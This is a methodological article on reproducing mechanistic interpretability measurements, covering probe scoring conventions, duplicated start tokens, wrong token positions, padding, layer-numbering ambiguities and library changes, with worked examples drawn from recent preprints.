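# Reproducing interpretability results: independent reimplementation, protocol records and unrecorded measurement conventions

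## What an interpretability measurement consists of and what it means to reproduce one

Interpretability is the part of machine learning that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two main approaches. Researchers either take the network apart and try to work out what each part does, or start from a concept people already have and look for parts of the network that correspond to it. Both kinds of work report numbers, such as how accurately a classifier can read a concept off the network's internal state, or how far the output shifts when researchers disable a component. Reproducing such a result means obtaining the number a second time, but it is hard to specify what must stay the same for the second number to count as the same measurement. The answer depends on how a language model processes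 text.

### From text to activations

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that operates on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer, its token id. For many models, the input should begin with a single special start token, often abbreviated BOS. Input to chat models should also follow a chat template, the fixed text and special tokens that wrap each message and mark who wrote it.

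The transformer looks up a vector for each token id, hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vector at every token, computes something from it, and adds the result back to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. Inside a layer, units called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each token into probabilities for the next token.

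An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one token. Reading the residual stream once per layer yields 3,200 activations for a 100-token prompt in a 32-layer model, and each layer has other places to read. Anyone measuring activations has to choose a hook point (the exact place in the computation) and a token position.

Four tools recur in the literature. The first is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict some property of the input or output. To build one, a researcher collects labelled texts, records an activation for each, and fits one weight per dimension so that the weighted sum separates the classes. An accurate probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not that the network uses it, because probes detect correlations, as Sharkey and colleagues point out.

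A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller model trained without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers try to interpret latents by looking at the text on which they are active.

The other two tools change the computation instead of reading it. An ablation removes or replaces part of the model to see how the output changes. In an experiment reported in *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an AI research system set a single attention head of the small open model Pythia-1B to zero, and the model's accuracy on questions about what another person believes fell from 0.86 to 0.34. Ablations are also the usual evidence for a circuit, a subset of components and connections said to carry out some behaviour. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to activations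 to change what the model does. It can be, for instance, the difference between the model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts.

### A probe measurement, link by link

The probe is the simplest of these tools, but even a probe score that appears in a paper as one number results from a series of operations. The researcher could have done each operation differently. We call each choice of how to do an operation a convention.

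| Link in the chain | Where a convention enters |
|---|---|
| Text | The exact string, including trailing spaces; which examples of the dataset, and how many |
| Chat template | Whether to apply one; whether to add a system message; whether to end with the marker that opens the model's reply |
| Token ids | The tokenizer version; whether the tokenizer adds a start token on top of the one in the template |
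| Activation | The layer, and whether numbering starts at 0 or 1; before or after the layer adds its result; which token |
| Pooling | One position, or the mean or maximum over several; whether special tokens count |
| Centring and scaling | Which data supply the mean and standard deviation; one scale per dimension or one overall |
| Score | Whether high means present or absent; whether a logistic function follows |
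| Threshold | Carried over from the training data, or fitted again on the test data |
| Metric | AUROC, accuracy or another; one figure over all data, or an average over datasets |

The links for centring, scaling and scoring fit into one formula:

s = w·(h − m)/σ + b

The probe's score is s = b + Σᵢ wᵢ(hᵢ − mᵢ)/σᵢ, where i runs over dimensions, h is the activation after any pooling, w contains the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The vectors m and σ contain the mean and standard deviation of each activation dimension over a reference set.

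The same probe can be rewritten to apply directly to the raw activation by dividing each weight by its σᵢ and subtracting the sum of wᵢmᵢ/σᵢ from b. Both forms give identical scores, but if the rewritten weights are used in code written for the original form, the code will centre and scale twice without raising an error. Using the wrong layer or token can also go unnoticed, because a probe accepts any vector of the right length, and every layer and token of the residual stream supplies one. When scores are pooled over tokens, averaging the activations and then scoring gives the same result as scoring each token and then averaging, because the formula is linear apart from a constant, but the order matters when taking maxima.

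A silent measurement difference occurs when two runs are reported as measuring the same thing but follow different conventions, and no error reveals the mismatch. The difference often shows up in the final number, but it doesn't have to.

### An error that the metric misses

In an invented paper, a probe gives two positive examples scores of 3 and 2, and two negative examples scores of 1 and 0. The paper counts any score above 1.5 as a positive prediction, so all four predictions are correct and accuracy is 100%. It also reports AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. The positive example scores higher in all four possible pairs, so AUROC is 1.

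Now suppose somebody reimplements the probe but forgets to subtract the mean. This raises every score by the same amount, w·m/σ. If that amount is 2, the positives now score 5 and 4 and the negatives 3 and 2. Each positive still scores higher than each negative, so AUROC is still 1. But every score is now above the threshold of 1.5, so the probe classifies all four examples as positive and accuracy drops to 50%.

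If the original paper reported only AUROC, the reimplementation matches it exactly despite being wrong. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it is unchanged by any strictly increasing transformation applied equally to every example, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a positive factor, or applying a logistic function at the end. Leaving out σ can change AUROC, because dividing each dimension by its own σ changes the relative weight of the dimensions and can reorder the examples.

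Accuracy can also miss changes that AUROC detects. Suppose (again invented) that the positives score 3 and 1 and the negatives 2 and 0, with the threshold still at 1.5. Accuracy is 50% and AUROC is 0.75. Exchanging the 3 and the 2 leaves accuracy at 50% but lowers AUROC to 0.5. Fitting a fresh threshold to the faulty probe's scores, though well meant, would hide the missing mean altogether, because a threshold of 3.5 brings accuracy back to 100%.

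Two implementations can agree on one number without making the same measurement. The scores of individual examples are much harder to match by accident, and they also help diagnose a mismatch. For example, a gap of exactly 2 on every example suggests a missing constant rather than an error such as a wrong layer.

### Rerun, reimplementation and replication

The value of a match also depends on what the second team did, and it is clearer to name that activity than to call it "reproducibility", because papers use the term differently. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) uses it to mean that an independent team obtained the reported results with the original authors' code and data. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) uses "independent reproducibility" to mean obtaining the results without the original authors' code.

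A rerun executes the original code on the same inputs. It can expose missing files, incompatible library versions, uncontrolled randomness, and numbers copied incorrectly into the paper. It cannot expose a convention that is in the code but missing from the paper, because both runs share it. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe several ways in which paper and code differ: details that appear only in the code, code that does not match its description, and mistakes, such as training on test data, that a reader of the paper could not see and a rerun would repeat. Some checks test less than a rerun does. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) cites a 2016 study by Collberg and Proebsting that tried to execute the code of 601 computer systems papers but did not check whether the results were correct.

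In an independent reimplementation, a second team rewrites the measurement from its description. The team must choose how to fill any gaps in the description, and its results may differ from the original where its choices do. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI evaluator that checks interpretability projects by running them. One of these projects was another AI agent's attempt to find the circuit a model uses to complete acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The agent reported a correlation score of 0.66. The evaluator, which followed the stated instructions without access to the report, got 0.72, and the discrepancy appeared in all three of its runs. The cause was that the agent's code looped over only the first 20 examples, which the agent had not mentioned. Rerunning that loop would have used the same 20 examples. A human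 expert who reviewed the project with the same checklist as the evaluator found nothing wrong with it.

A mismatch does not show which team is right, though. The new code may have its own bug, or the description may allow both readings. A match is not conclusive either, both for the reason given in the AUROC example and because two teams that build on the same software library inherit the same defaults, so their agreement provides little evidence about those defaults.

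Whether a result counts as reproduced also depends on conventions, such as how closely it must match the original. Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, distinguish an identical outcome from a different outcome that leads to the same conclusion. Bai and colleagues allow a deviation of 5%. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), twelve independent agent runs on four papers differed in how they divided a paper into targets and in their rules for accepting evidence.

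A replication on new models or data tests whether the finding holds elsewhere. It can show that a result was peculiar to one model, which neither a rerun nor a reimplementation on the original model can do. If it fails, the cause may be the new model or a changed convention, and the failure alone does not show which.

It is unclear which properties of a component should carry over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason to expect head 3 to do the same job in two models. He proposes five ways components might correspond: what they do, where they sit, when in training they appear, how they interact with other components, and which region of weight-space they occupy. He tests this on heads that attend to the immediately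 preceding token, using four sizes of Pythia and nine training runs per size that differ only in random seed. For each head, he averages the attention from every token, starting with the second, to the token before it. These heads emerged at about the same point in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their position varied more. A footnote adds that the timing results held under an alternative measure, such as dividing by a token's attention to itself, but the position results did not, so the findings about position depended partly on the choice of formula.

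### How often reproduction succeeds

Raff's study is the best-known attempt to count successful reimplementations in machine learning. Between 2012 and 2017 Raff tried to implement 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, and excluded any paper whose released code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. A claimed speed-up counted as confirmed if his code reached the right order of magnitude, and as a last resort he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones. He reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%.

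Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which ones correlated with successful reproduction. Readability had the strongest relationship, but he defined it as the number of readings he needed before he had a complete implementation, so some of that correlation probably follows from the definition. Papers that specified their hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) were reproduced more often, as were papers with more tables. Raff suspects that tables help because they give the implementer an exact target, which graphs do not. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often. Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a significant difference to whether he could reproduce a paper without using that code.

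Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, and one of the 24 whose authors did not. The replies may have supplied information missing from the papers, but Raff notes that a reply could also have made him try harder.

All of this evidence comes from one implementer, Raff, who chose papers that suited his interests and his software library. He kept no record of why attempts failed. From memory, he lists unclear notation, missing steps, gradients that the paper left to the reader, and cases in which he believed his code matched the description but some "minor" unstated detail made a big difference. The last is the silent measurement difference described earlier, but large enough to notice. Recording only whether an attempt succeeded also leaves out the effort it took. Raff's longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off.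 A follow-up, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), models the time to a working implementation.

None of the newer estimates repeats Raff's design. Gundersen and colleagues took 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight whose data or hardware they could not obtain, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the rest. They at least partly reproduced six of the seven studies that shared code and data, and five of the fifteen that shared only data. Failure was associated with poor documentation of data but not with poor documentation of code, provided the code was available. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) applies these two rates to the field's sharing habits and estimates that reproducibility rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The two rates come from 22 studies, and nobody tested the papers the estimate covers. Sharing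 habits may also be changing again, since Hicsonmez and colleagues find that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five large conferences they surveyed.

The most recent work uses AI agents to reproduce results. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained weights, on 27% where it had to train the model itself, and on 12% where it had to write the code. Another agent, Muse Spark 1.2, succeeded on 15% of that last group. These rates depend on the agents' ability at least as much as on the papers. No human attempted the same tasks, and Claude, GPT and Gemini models were left out because of cost. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent ran a faithful experiment but its result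 fell outside the tolerance, and Salunkhe and colleagues cannot say whether the agent or ordinary random variation was the cause. In another 63, the largest group of outright errors, the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against a number in the paper. An earlier benchmark, PaperBench, did compare agents with humans. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that experts scored 41% on replicating papers from ICML 2024, another large conference, and the best agent scored 27%.

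An open event around ICML 2026 produced much larger numbers, but they come from a third-party summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, which is weak evidence. Participants with coding agents examined 2,226 papers. Automated judges found that 51% had at least one verified claim and that 266 had fully reproduced results. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

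There is even less evidence for interpretability in particular. Bai and colleagues applied their evaluator to 30 projects, ten from published human research and twenty by AI agents, and over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure. The failures were less serious than that rate suggests, because a check counted as passed only if it passed in all three runs, and the checklist penalises redundant code as well as wrong results. Most were execution problems, such as missing packages, mismatched array shapes and, in one human-written repository, a notebook that would not open. Another repository lacked the code for the probe analysis reported in its paper. The three human graders used for comparison also co-wrote the study. Still, an evaluator that could read the code but not run it agreed with them far less often than the full version did, which bears directly on how to check such work.

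Wang and colleagues come closer to reimplementation. They gave their system and two others one claim from each of 16 interpretability papers, withheld the papers and their code, and asked human experts to grade the resulting experiments. Their own system scored between 83% and 92% on the four grading dimensions. These scores measure procedure, such as clean data splits and proper controls, not what share of the 16 claims held up. A system whose experiment contradicted the original paper could still earn full marks for its conclusion if it explained the discrepancy plausibly.

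## Probes that read the wrong token

A mistake in tokenising the text or choosing the token position gives a probe the wrong vector, even though the probe's weights and formula are unchanged. Two 2026 preprints report such mistakes in their own pipelines.

### A start token added twice

Many automatic fact-checkers first have a language model split a passage into separate claims. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, Yen (2026) tested whether the model sometimes replaces a fact in the passage with one from its training. Yen changed a year in each of 176 biographies and collected the claims in which the model contradicted the altered text, usually by restoring the original year. Yen then trained a linear probe on a better-known kind of conflict, question-answering examples whose passages contradict the memorised answer, and applied it to the collected claims to see whether the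 two kinds are similar.

On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the code put two start tokens at the head of the input instead of one. The probe's AUROC was 0.534, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 0.59, which is indistinguishable from chance. Because of the extra token, this result doesn't establish that the probe fails to transfer to these claims in Mistral.

The duplicate comes from two steps that are each correct on their own. A chat template writes the start token into the string it produces, as Mistral AI's documentation shows for its own models. If code then passes that string to the tokenizer, the tokenizer adds another start token by default. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used model library, warns about this and advises either turning off automatic special tokens when tokenizing the string or having the template function produce the token ids itself.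 Qwen's template has no start token, so the same code can work correctly on Qwen and go wrong on Mistral. Yen's main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Whether anyone notices a duplicate start token depends on the software. A user's report on a Hugging Face model page shows the token ids from an official example for a Llama model, which begin with the start token, 128000, twice. The code raised no error, and a reply said the duplicate did not seem to affect output quality much. Another user, in a post titled *about bos token*, had software that checks for duplicates and displayed a warning that the prompt now began with two start tokens. TransformerLens, a library built for interpretability work, adds a start token by default. Its function for converting text to tokens, as shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), does not check whether the text already has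 one.

A model's activations can change even when its output remains acceptable. The start token has an unusual role in many models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) studies "massive activations" across several model families. These are individual values that exceed 100 and are at least 1,000 times the median. They tend to occur on the first token and on delimiters, and attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, setting these values to zero raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 4.99 to about 26 million on one dataset. Replacing them with their average left it at 4.99, so the model depends on the values being present but not on how they vary between inputs. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, attention concentrated on the start token in every layer, and without that token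 it was split between the first word and the full stop.

Owen and colleagues did not test a duplicated start token, so the mechanism in Yen's case is a guess. A second copy shifts every later token by one position and gives attention heads two start tokens to attend to. A probe that locates its token by counting from the end still reads the intended token, but the model has computed that token's activation from a different input.

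Yen had also compared the released probe with a newly trained one, and both gave the same AUROC on Mistral. Retraining tests whether the released weights are corrupt or the original training run was a fluke. It couldn't detect the duplicate, because both probes used activations from prompts that had passed through the same two steps. In the terms of the previous section, this was closer to a rerun than to a reimplementation. The confidence interval couldn't show the error either, because it measures how much the result varies with the choice of claims while the tokenisation stays fixed. Printing the first few token ids of one prompt would have revealed the problem.

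After removing the duplicate, Yen got a different AUROC and a different choice of layer, but declined to interpret the corrected result, partly because Yen had not scored the Mistral claims with random directions for comparison. Yen did do this on Qwen, where the middle 95% of random directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91 in one comparison at the last layer. With so few claims, all so similar, an arbitrary direction can separate the classes well or rank them backwards. Neither the original 0.534 on Mistral nor a corrected AUROC of, say, 0.8 would therefore be good evidence of whether the probe transfers. The correction also changed the number of positive claims from 76 to 82, so the two runs did not score the same set.

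Yen has withdrawn an AUROC of 0.397 on Mistral, from an earlier run of the same pipeline, because it did not reproduce. The intermediate files from that run are lost, so nobody can check whether its prompts also had the duplicate. All of this comes from one single-author preprint, in which Yen is unusually open about errors in the work.

### Splitting pairs between training and test data

Yen also found an error in how the code split the probe's data into training and test sets. The question-answering dataset contains each example in two versions, one where the passage contradicts the memorised answer and one where it does not. The code assigned individual rows at random, so the two versions of an example often ended up in different sets. At layer 8 (counting the embeddings as layer 0), accuracy on the test rows was 0.244, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Yen kept both versions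 in the same set, accuracy was 0.56.

This leak between training and test data made accuracy look too low, although such leaks usually make it look too high. Suppose the activation for example i is cᵢ + d in the conflict version and cᵢ − d in the other, where cᵢ is everything the two versions share, such as the topic and most of the wording, and d is the effect of the conflict. If both versions are in the training set, cᵢ occurs once with each label, so it doesn't help the probe predict the label. If only the conflict version is in the training set, the probe can reduce its training error by associating cᵢ with "conflict". With thousands of dimensions and only 852 activations in total, counting both versions, it can do this for every such example. The other version is then in the test set with the same cᵢ and the opposite label, so the association gives the wrong answer.

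The d term pushes the prediction towards the right answer, but it determines the prediction only if it is large enough compared with what the probe has memorised. It is evidently small at layer 8, since accuracy there is only 0.56 even with a proper split. It is larger at the best layer, where accuracy with a proper split reaches about 0.88.

An accuracy of 0.244 looks wrong, but at a layer with a somewhat larger d, the two effects could roughly cancel and leave an unremarkable 0.5 or 0.6. This makes the leaky split especially misleading for choosing a layer, and the original pipeline used it for this, among other things. It selected layer 20. The leak may not have determined that choice, because layer 20 also reaches 0.88 with a proper split. But changing the split did affect the result on the claims. The confidence interval for the AUROC at layer 20 was 0.87 to 0.94 with the original split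 and 0.77 to 0.86 with the proper one. Some of that shift may be ordinary variation between training runs, since Yen found standard deviations of up to 0.10 across training splits.

### A newline in place of the answer

A duplicated token can make a real signal look like chance. Reading the wrong position can be harder to notice because the result may still be good, though worse than it should have been.

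*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 represents the choice between near-term and long-term outcomes. Each probe prompt contained a question followed by a short-term or long-term answer, all inside the user's turn, and the probe used the activation at the last position of the sequence. But Qwen3's chat template adds five tokens after the user's text, and the last is a newline that is the same in every prompt.

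When the researchers noticed the error, they read the activations at the last token of the answer instead. Accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the length (norm) of the steering vector derived from the activations rose from 2.62 to 30.30.

A probe could reach 93% on the newline, a token that never changes, because attention heads in every layer copy information from earlier tokens into its activation. The model is about to write its reply at that point, so information about the question is useful there. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so the probe looks successful, and nothing in the score suggests that a position five tokens earlier would be better. Probing the embeddings would have revealed the error, because the vector at the newline is identical in all prompts before the first layer and no probe could do better than chance on it.

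Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the old steering vector as "essentially normalized noise", which is hard to reconcile with its 93% accuracy. The norm is also weaker evidence than it looks, because how well a direction separates two classes depends on the distance between their averages relative to the spread within each class. Activations at a fixed token probably vary less, so both the distance and the spread would be smaller. For example, a distance of 2.6 with a spread of 1 separates the classes better than a distance of 30 with a spread of 20. Rios-Sialer and colleagues do not compare how well the two vectors steer the model.

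The norm matters to anyone who reuses the method, because researchers usually multiply a steering vector by a chosen strength before adding it to the activations. Unless the code first rescales the vector to a standard length, the same stated strength would produce an intervention more than eleven times larger with the new vector than with the old.

The gain in accuracy is also small in absolute terms. The probe was tested on 120 prompts, a fifth of the 600 with stored activations, so 99.2% accuracy means one error and 93% means about eight. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept both members of each pair on the same side of the train-test split because they worried that the probe could otherwise use the shared question text as a shortcut. Given Yen's result, that shortcut would more likely have lowered the accuracy than raised it, since the two members have opposite labels.

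The newline may not have been the wrong place to look. In another experiment in the same preprint, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compare the tokens between the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. The model's preference becomes clearer from one token to the next, and short-term and long-term choices are cleanly separated at the word "assistant", immediately before the newline. That experiment used differently formatted prompts, so the two results don't contradict each other. The last token of an answer may be better for reading which kind of answer the text contains, and the tokens just before the reply may be better for reading what the model is about to choose. Higher accuracy alone doesn't settle which of these a study should measure.

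*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) makes the same choice deliberately. It compares probes trained on the end-of-turn marker after the user's message, the word that names the assistant's role, the final newline, and an average over the text of the task. It uses the newline for Qwen-3.5-122B and the end-of-turn marker for Gemma-3-27B. The average does visibly worse on Gemma. Probes trained at different positions point in nearly the same direction in the middle and later layers, so the choice makes only a modest difference for this concept. A template token can be a good place to read, provided the researcher knows it is a template token and reports it.

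### What "last token" refers to

A paper that says only "we read the last token" has not named a position. Take an invented message, "I would rather wait ten years", and suppose that each word is one token. The table counts backwards from the end of the prompt after the template has been applied, including whatever opens the model's reply. The Qwen3 column follows the template that Rios-Sialer and colleagues print, and the Mistral column follows Mistral AI's documentation. The Llama 3.1 template appears in a forum question, *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?*

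| Position | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | newline | double newline | marker that closes the user's message |
| −2 | "assistant" | marker that closes the role name | "years" |
| −3 | marker that opens a turn | "assistant" | "ten" |
| −4 | newline | marker that opens the role name | "wait" |
| −5 | marker that ends the user's turn | marker that ends the user's turn | "rather" |
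| −6 | "years" | "years" | "would" |

The token at position −2 is a word from the message in Mistral, a role name in Qwen3 and a piece of punctuation in Llama. Even within one model, the token at a given position depends on whether the code includes the opening of the reply. Without it, position −1 in Llama is the marker that ends the user's turn.

Batching can also change which token a probe reads. When code processes several texts together, it adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. If the padding goes on the right, position −1 is a padding token for every text except the longest. The same text can then give a different activation depending on which other texts are in its batch. TransformerLens uses the tokenizer's padding side, or the right if none is set.

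Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, encountered this problem across six models. To build a direction that separates prompts a model treats as a test from prompts it treats as real use, they used yes/no questions with the answers "(A)" and "(B)". Reading at a fixed position often gave them the activation of a padding or end-of-sequence token. They switched to the closing bracket of the answer and list its position for each model, which is −3 in the three Gemma 3 models and Llama-3 8B, and −2 in the two Phi-3 models. They do not report how much this changed their results.

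Unlike most papers, Singh and Chaudhary's lists the positions, but it does not print the strings, and an index is only meaningful together with the string it counts through. In the Llama 3.1 template, a single end-of-turn marker follows a finished reply, which would put the closing bracket at −2 and the letter before it at −3. If the opening of another reply follows, the bracket is at −6. Singh and Chaudhary used an earlier Llama 3 model and may have formatted the text differently or had an extra token at the end, so −3 may well be right, but a reader cannot tell without the strings.

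Searching for a token is a safer way to find the position. Rios-Sialer and colleagues now look for the last end-of-turn marker and step back by one, which works whether or not the prompt includes the opening of a reply. This fails when the conversation already contains a finished reply from the model, because the last marker then closes that reply and the code reads the model's words instead of the user's.

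### Averages that include padding and special tokens

Averaging over all tokens still requires a choice of which tokens to include. Singh and Chaudhary build their direction at the closing bracket, but test it on new prompts by scoring every token and taking the mean. The resulting AUROCs range from 0.22 to 0.79 across layers and models. They choose layers for steering partly from these AUROCs, so the averaging affects the steering experiments as well as the reported scores.

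The start token can distort such a mean. In a transformer that reads from left to right, the first token receives no information from later ones, so its activation is the same in every prompt. Let P be its score and n the number of tokens in the prompt. The mean then includes a contribution of P/n, which depends on nothing but length. If P is 500, it adds 5 to the average of a 100-token prompt and 2.5 to that of a 200-token prompt. For ordinary tokens that would hardly matter, but Owen and colleagues found massive activations in the Gemma 3 models that Singh and Chaudhary tested, and found them to be larger with a start token than without. If test-like prompts tend to be shorter or longer than realistic ones, the average could separate them by length alone. Singh and Chaudhary do not say whether they excluded special tokens. (The start token distorts the explained variance of sparse autoencoders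 too, as a later section describes.)

Padding has a larger effect in speech models. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, trained probes to read a speaker's sex, age and accent from three speech recognition models, Whisper, HuBERT and Wav2Vec2. The pipeline extends each short recording to a fixed length, 30 seconds for HuBERT and Wav2Vec2 and 3,000 frames for Whisper, and then averages the activations over time. It does not leave out the padded part. For a recording that fills n of T time steps, the result is

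h̄ = (n/T)·h_speech + (1 − n/T)·h_padding

where each h on the right is the average over that part of the input. With five seconds of speech in a 30-second input, padding accounts for five sixths of the average.

The average therefore depends on the length of the recording, and a probe can use that. In one of the two datasets, every speaker reads the same passage, so length reflects reading speed, which may well differ between native and non-native speakers. Attention may also copy information about the speaker into the padded positions, as it does into Qwen3's newline, so removing those positions could either lower or raise the scores. Bourrel and colleagues list the missing mask among their limitations but do not rerun the probes with one. Their best scores for predicting a speaker's sex, 0.924 to 0.941 against 0.5 for guessing, are probably too high for padding alone to explain. An effect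 of length is more plausible for the accent scores, which range from 0.544 to 0.696 against 0.19 for guessing.

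## Layer numbers and library changes that move the measurement

A probe can also read the right token at the wrong layer without raising an error. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations, and a probe reading from the wrong one is likely to lose just a little accuracy.

### What "layer 20" refers to

Many researchers get their activations from transformers, Hugging Face's model library. For a model with L layers, it returns a list of L + 1 hidden states, numbered from 0. Entry 0 is the embedding, the vector before any layer has run, and entry 1 is the residual stream after the first layer. In the library's Qwen2 and Llama code, the last entry is the last layer's output after the model's final normalisation, so the list does not include that layer's raw output. Other models may differ. Hugging Face's *模型输出*, the Chinese edition of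 a documentation page on model outputs, notes that the last entry does not always equal what the library separately returns as the last hidden state.

In a 28-layer model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, "layer 20" can refer to three different vectors:

| Naming | Vector | Entry in Hugging Face's list |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 20 of the list | Residual stream after 20 layers | 20 |
| Layer 20, counting layers from 1 | Residual stream after 20 layers | 20 |
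| Layer 20, counting layers from 0 | Residual stream after 21 layers | 21 |
| TransformerLens, block 20, `resid_pre` | Residual stream after 20 layers | 20 |
| TransformerLens, block 20, `resid_mid` | After 20 layers and the attention half of the next | none |
| TransformerLens, block 20, `resid_post` | Residual stream after 21 layers | 21 |

Yen, whose start-token error the previous section described, counts the embedding as layer 0, so layer 20 is entry 20. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), layer 20 is entry 21. Tsatsos trained probes to separate unsafe from safe prompts on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. On the main test set, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.011 to +0.027.

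Tsatsos gives the layer numbering in full in an appendix. The code drops entry 0, so "layer j" is entry j + 1, and every layer is the raw residual stream except the last, which is normalised. Tsatsos also identifies the results that this normalisation affected. The study chose a layer separately in each of eight cross-validation rounds. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it chose the last layer, number 27, in one round and layers 17 to 19 in the other seven.

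Normalisation in these models replaces a vector x with

norm(x) = γ ⊙ x / rms(x)

where rms(x) is the root mean square of the entries of x, γ is a learned gain for each dimension, and ⊙ multiplies dimension by dimension. A probe that standardises its inputs cancels γ, provided it takes its means and standard deviations from normalised vectors too. It can't cancel the division by rms(x), which differs from token to token. The eighth round is therefore a valid measurement, but of something slightly different from the seven it is averaged with. Its influence was probably small. When Tsatsos fixed the layer at 18 for this model, and at one layer for each of the others, the changes on one type of successor ranged from −0.013 to +0.011, compared with −0.011 to +0.010 before.

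The appendix describes the numbering exactly for transformers 5.19.0, whose source code Tsatsos checked, but it is unclear which version produced the results. The installation script did not fix a version, and a runtime queried after the experiments had 5.20.1.

Off-by-one readings are just as easy to make with interventions. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* copies activations from one prompt into another at the start of each layer to find where GPT-2 small moves a name to the final token. It notes that the heads responsible are in layers 7 and 8, not 8 and 9, because the code patches the residual stream before each layer runs. Elsewhere in the notebook, the text describes ablating head 7 in layer 0, but the code sets head 8 to zero. The loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, and a reader can't tell from either value which head was ablated.

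Even an unambiguous layer number may not be comparable across models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, swapped activations between prompts with and without harmful content and compared how strongly each direction of the swap affected refusal. At layer 16 the asymmetry score was +0.82 for a Llama model and −0.20 for an OLMo model, a gap of 1.03. At layer 12 the scores were −0.28 and −0.54, a gap of 0.26. Llama's refusals looked easy to trigger and hard to undo at layer 16, apparently because refusal was already determined by then. Swaps that removed harmful content did reduce refusal in Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14. The interval on the layer 16 gap was wide (0.16 to 1.61), and there is none for the layer 12 gap.

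### When a layer's output changed type

A library update can change a measurement even if the measurement code stays the same. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, reports that from version 4.54 of transformers, Qwen and Llama layers return a tensor instead of a tuple. Dumas says the change caused silent bugs in "many interpretability experiments" but doesn't name any, so it is hard to tell how much published work they affected.

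Under the old behaviour, the activations were the first item in the tuple, and code that intercepted a layer's output took element [0] to get them. Applied to a tensor, the same [0] selects the first text in the batch. Suppose a batch has 8 texts of 100 tokens each, the model has 4,096 dimensions, `out` is what the layer returns, and `v` is a steering vector:

| Code | Before: `out` is a tuple | After: `out` is a tensor |
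|---|---|---|
| `out[0]` | [8, 100, 4096], all texts | [100, 4096], the first text only |
| `out[0][:, -1, :]` | [8, 4096], last token of each text | Error: too many indices |
| `out[0][:, -1]` | [8, 4096], last token of each text | [100], the last dimension of each token in the first text |
| `out[0][..., -1, :]` | [8, 4096], last token of each text | [4096], last token of the first text |
| `out[0].mean(dim=-2)` | [8, 4096], average over each text | [4096], average over the first text |
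| `out[0][:] += v` | Steers all 8 texts | Steers the first text |

Only the second line fails immediately. The third produces a vector of length 100, which causes an error when passed to a probe with 4,096 weights. The last three can run to the end, and they give the right values when the batch contains a single text, so a researcher who tests the code on one prompt after updating sees nothing wrong.

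With eight texts, the fourth and fifth lines give the probe only one vector, so it produces one score. If the code compares the resulting prediction with eight labels, PyTorch repeats the prediction to match. Accuracy is then the share of labels that equal the first text's prediction, which is 50% when the classes are balanced, the same as for a probe that has found nothing. The steering line steers only one text in eight, so the average effect is about an eighth of what it should be. This error is worse in a way, because the result looks like a real but weak effect.

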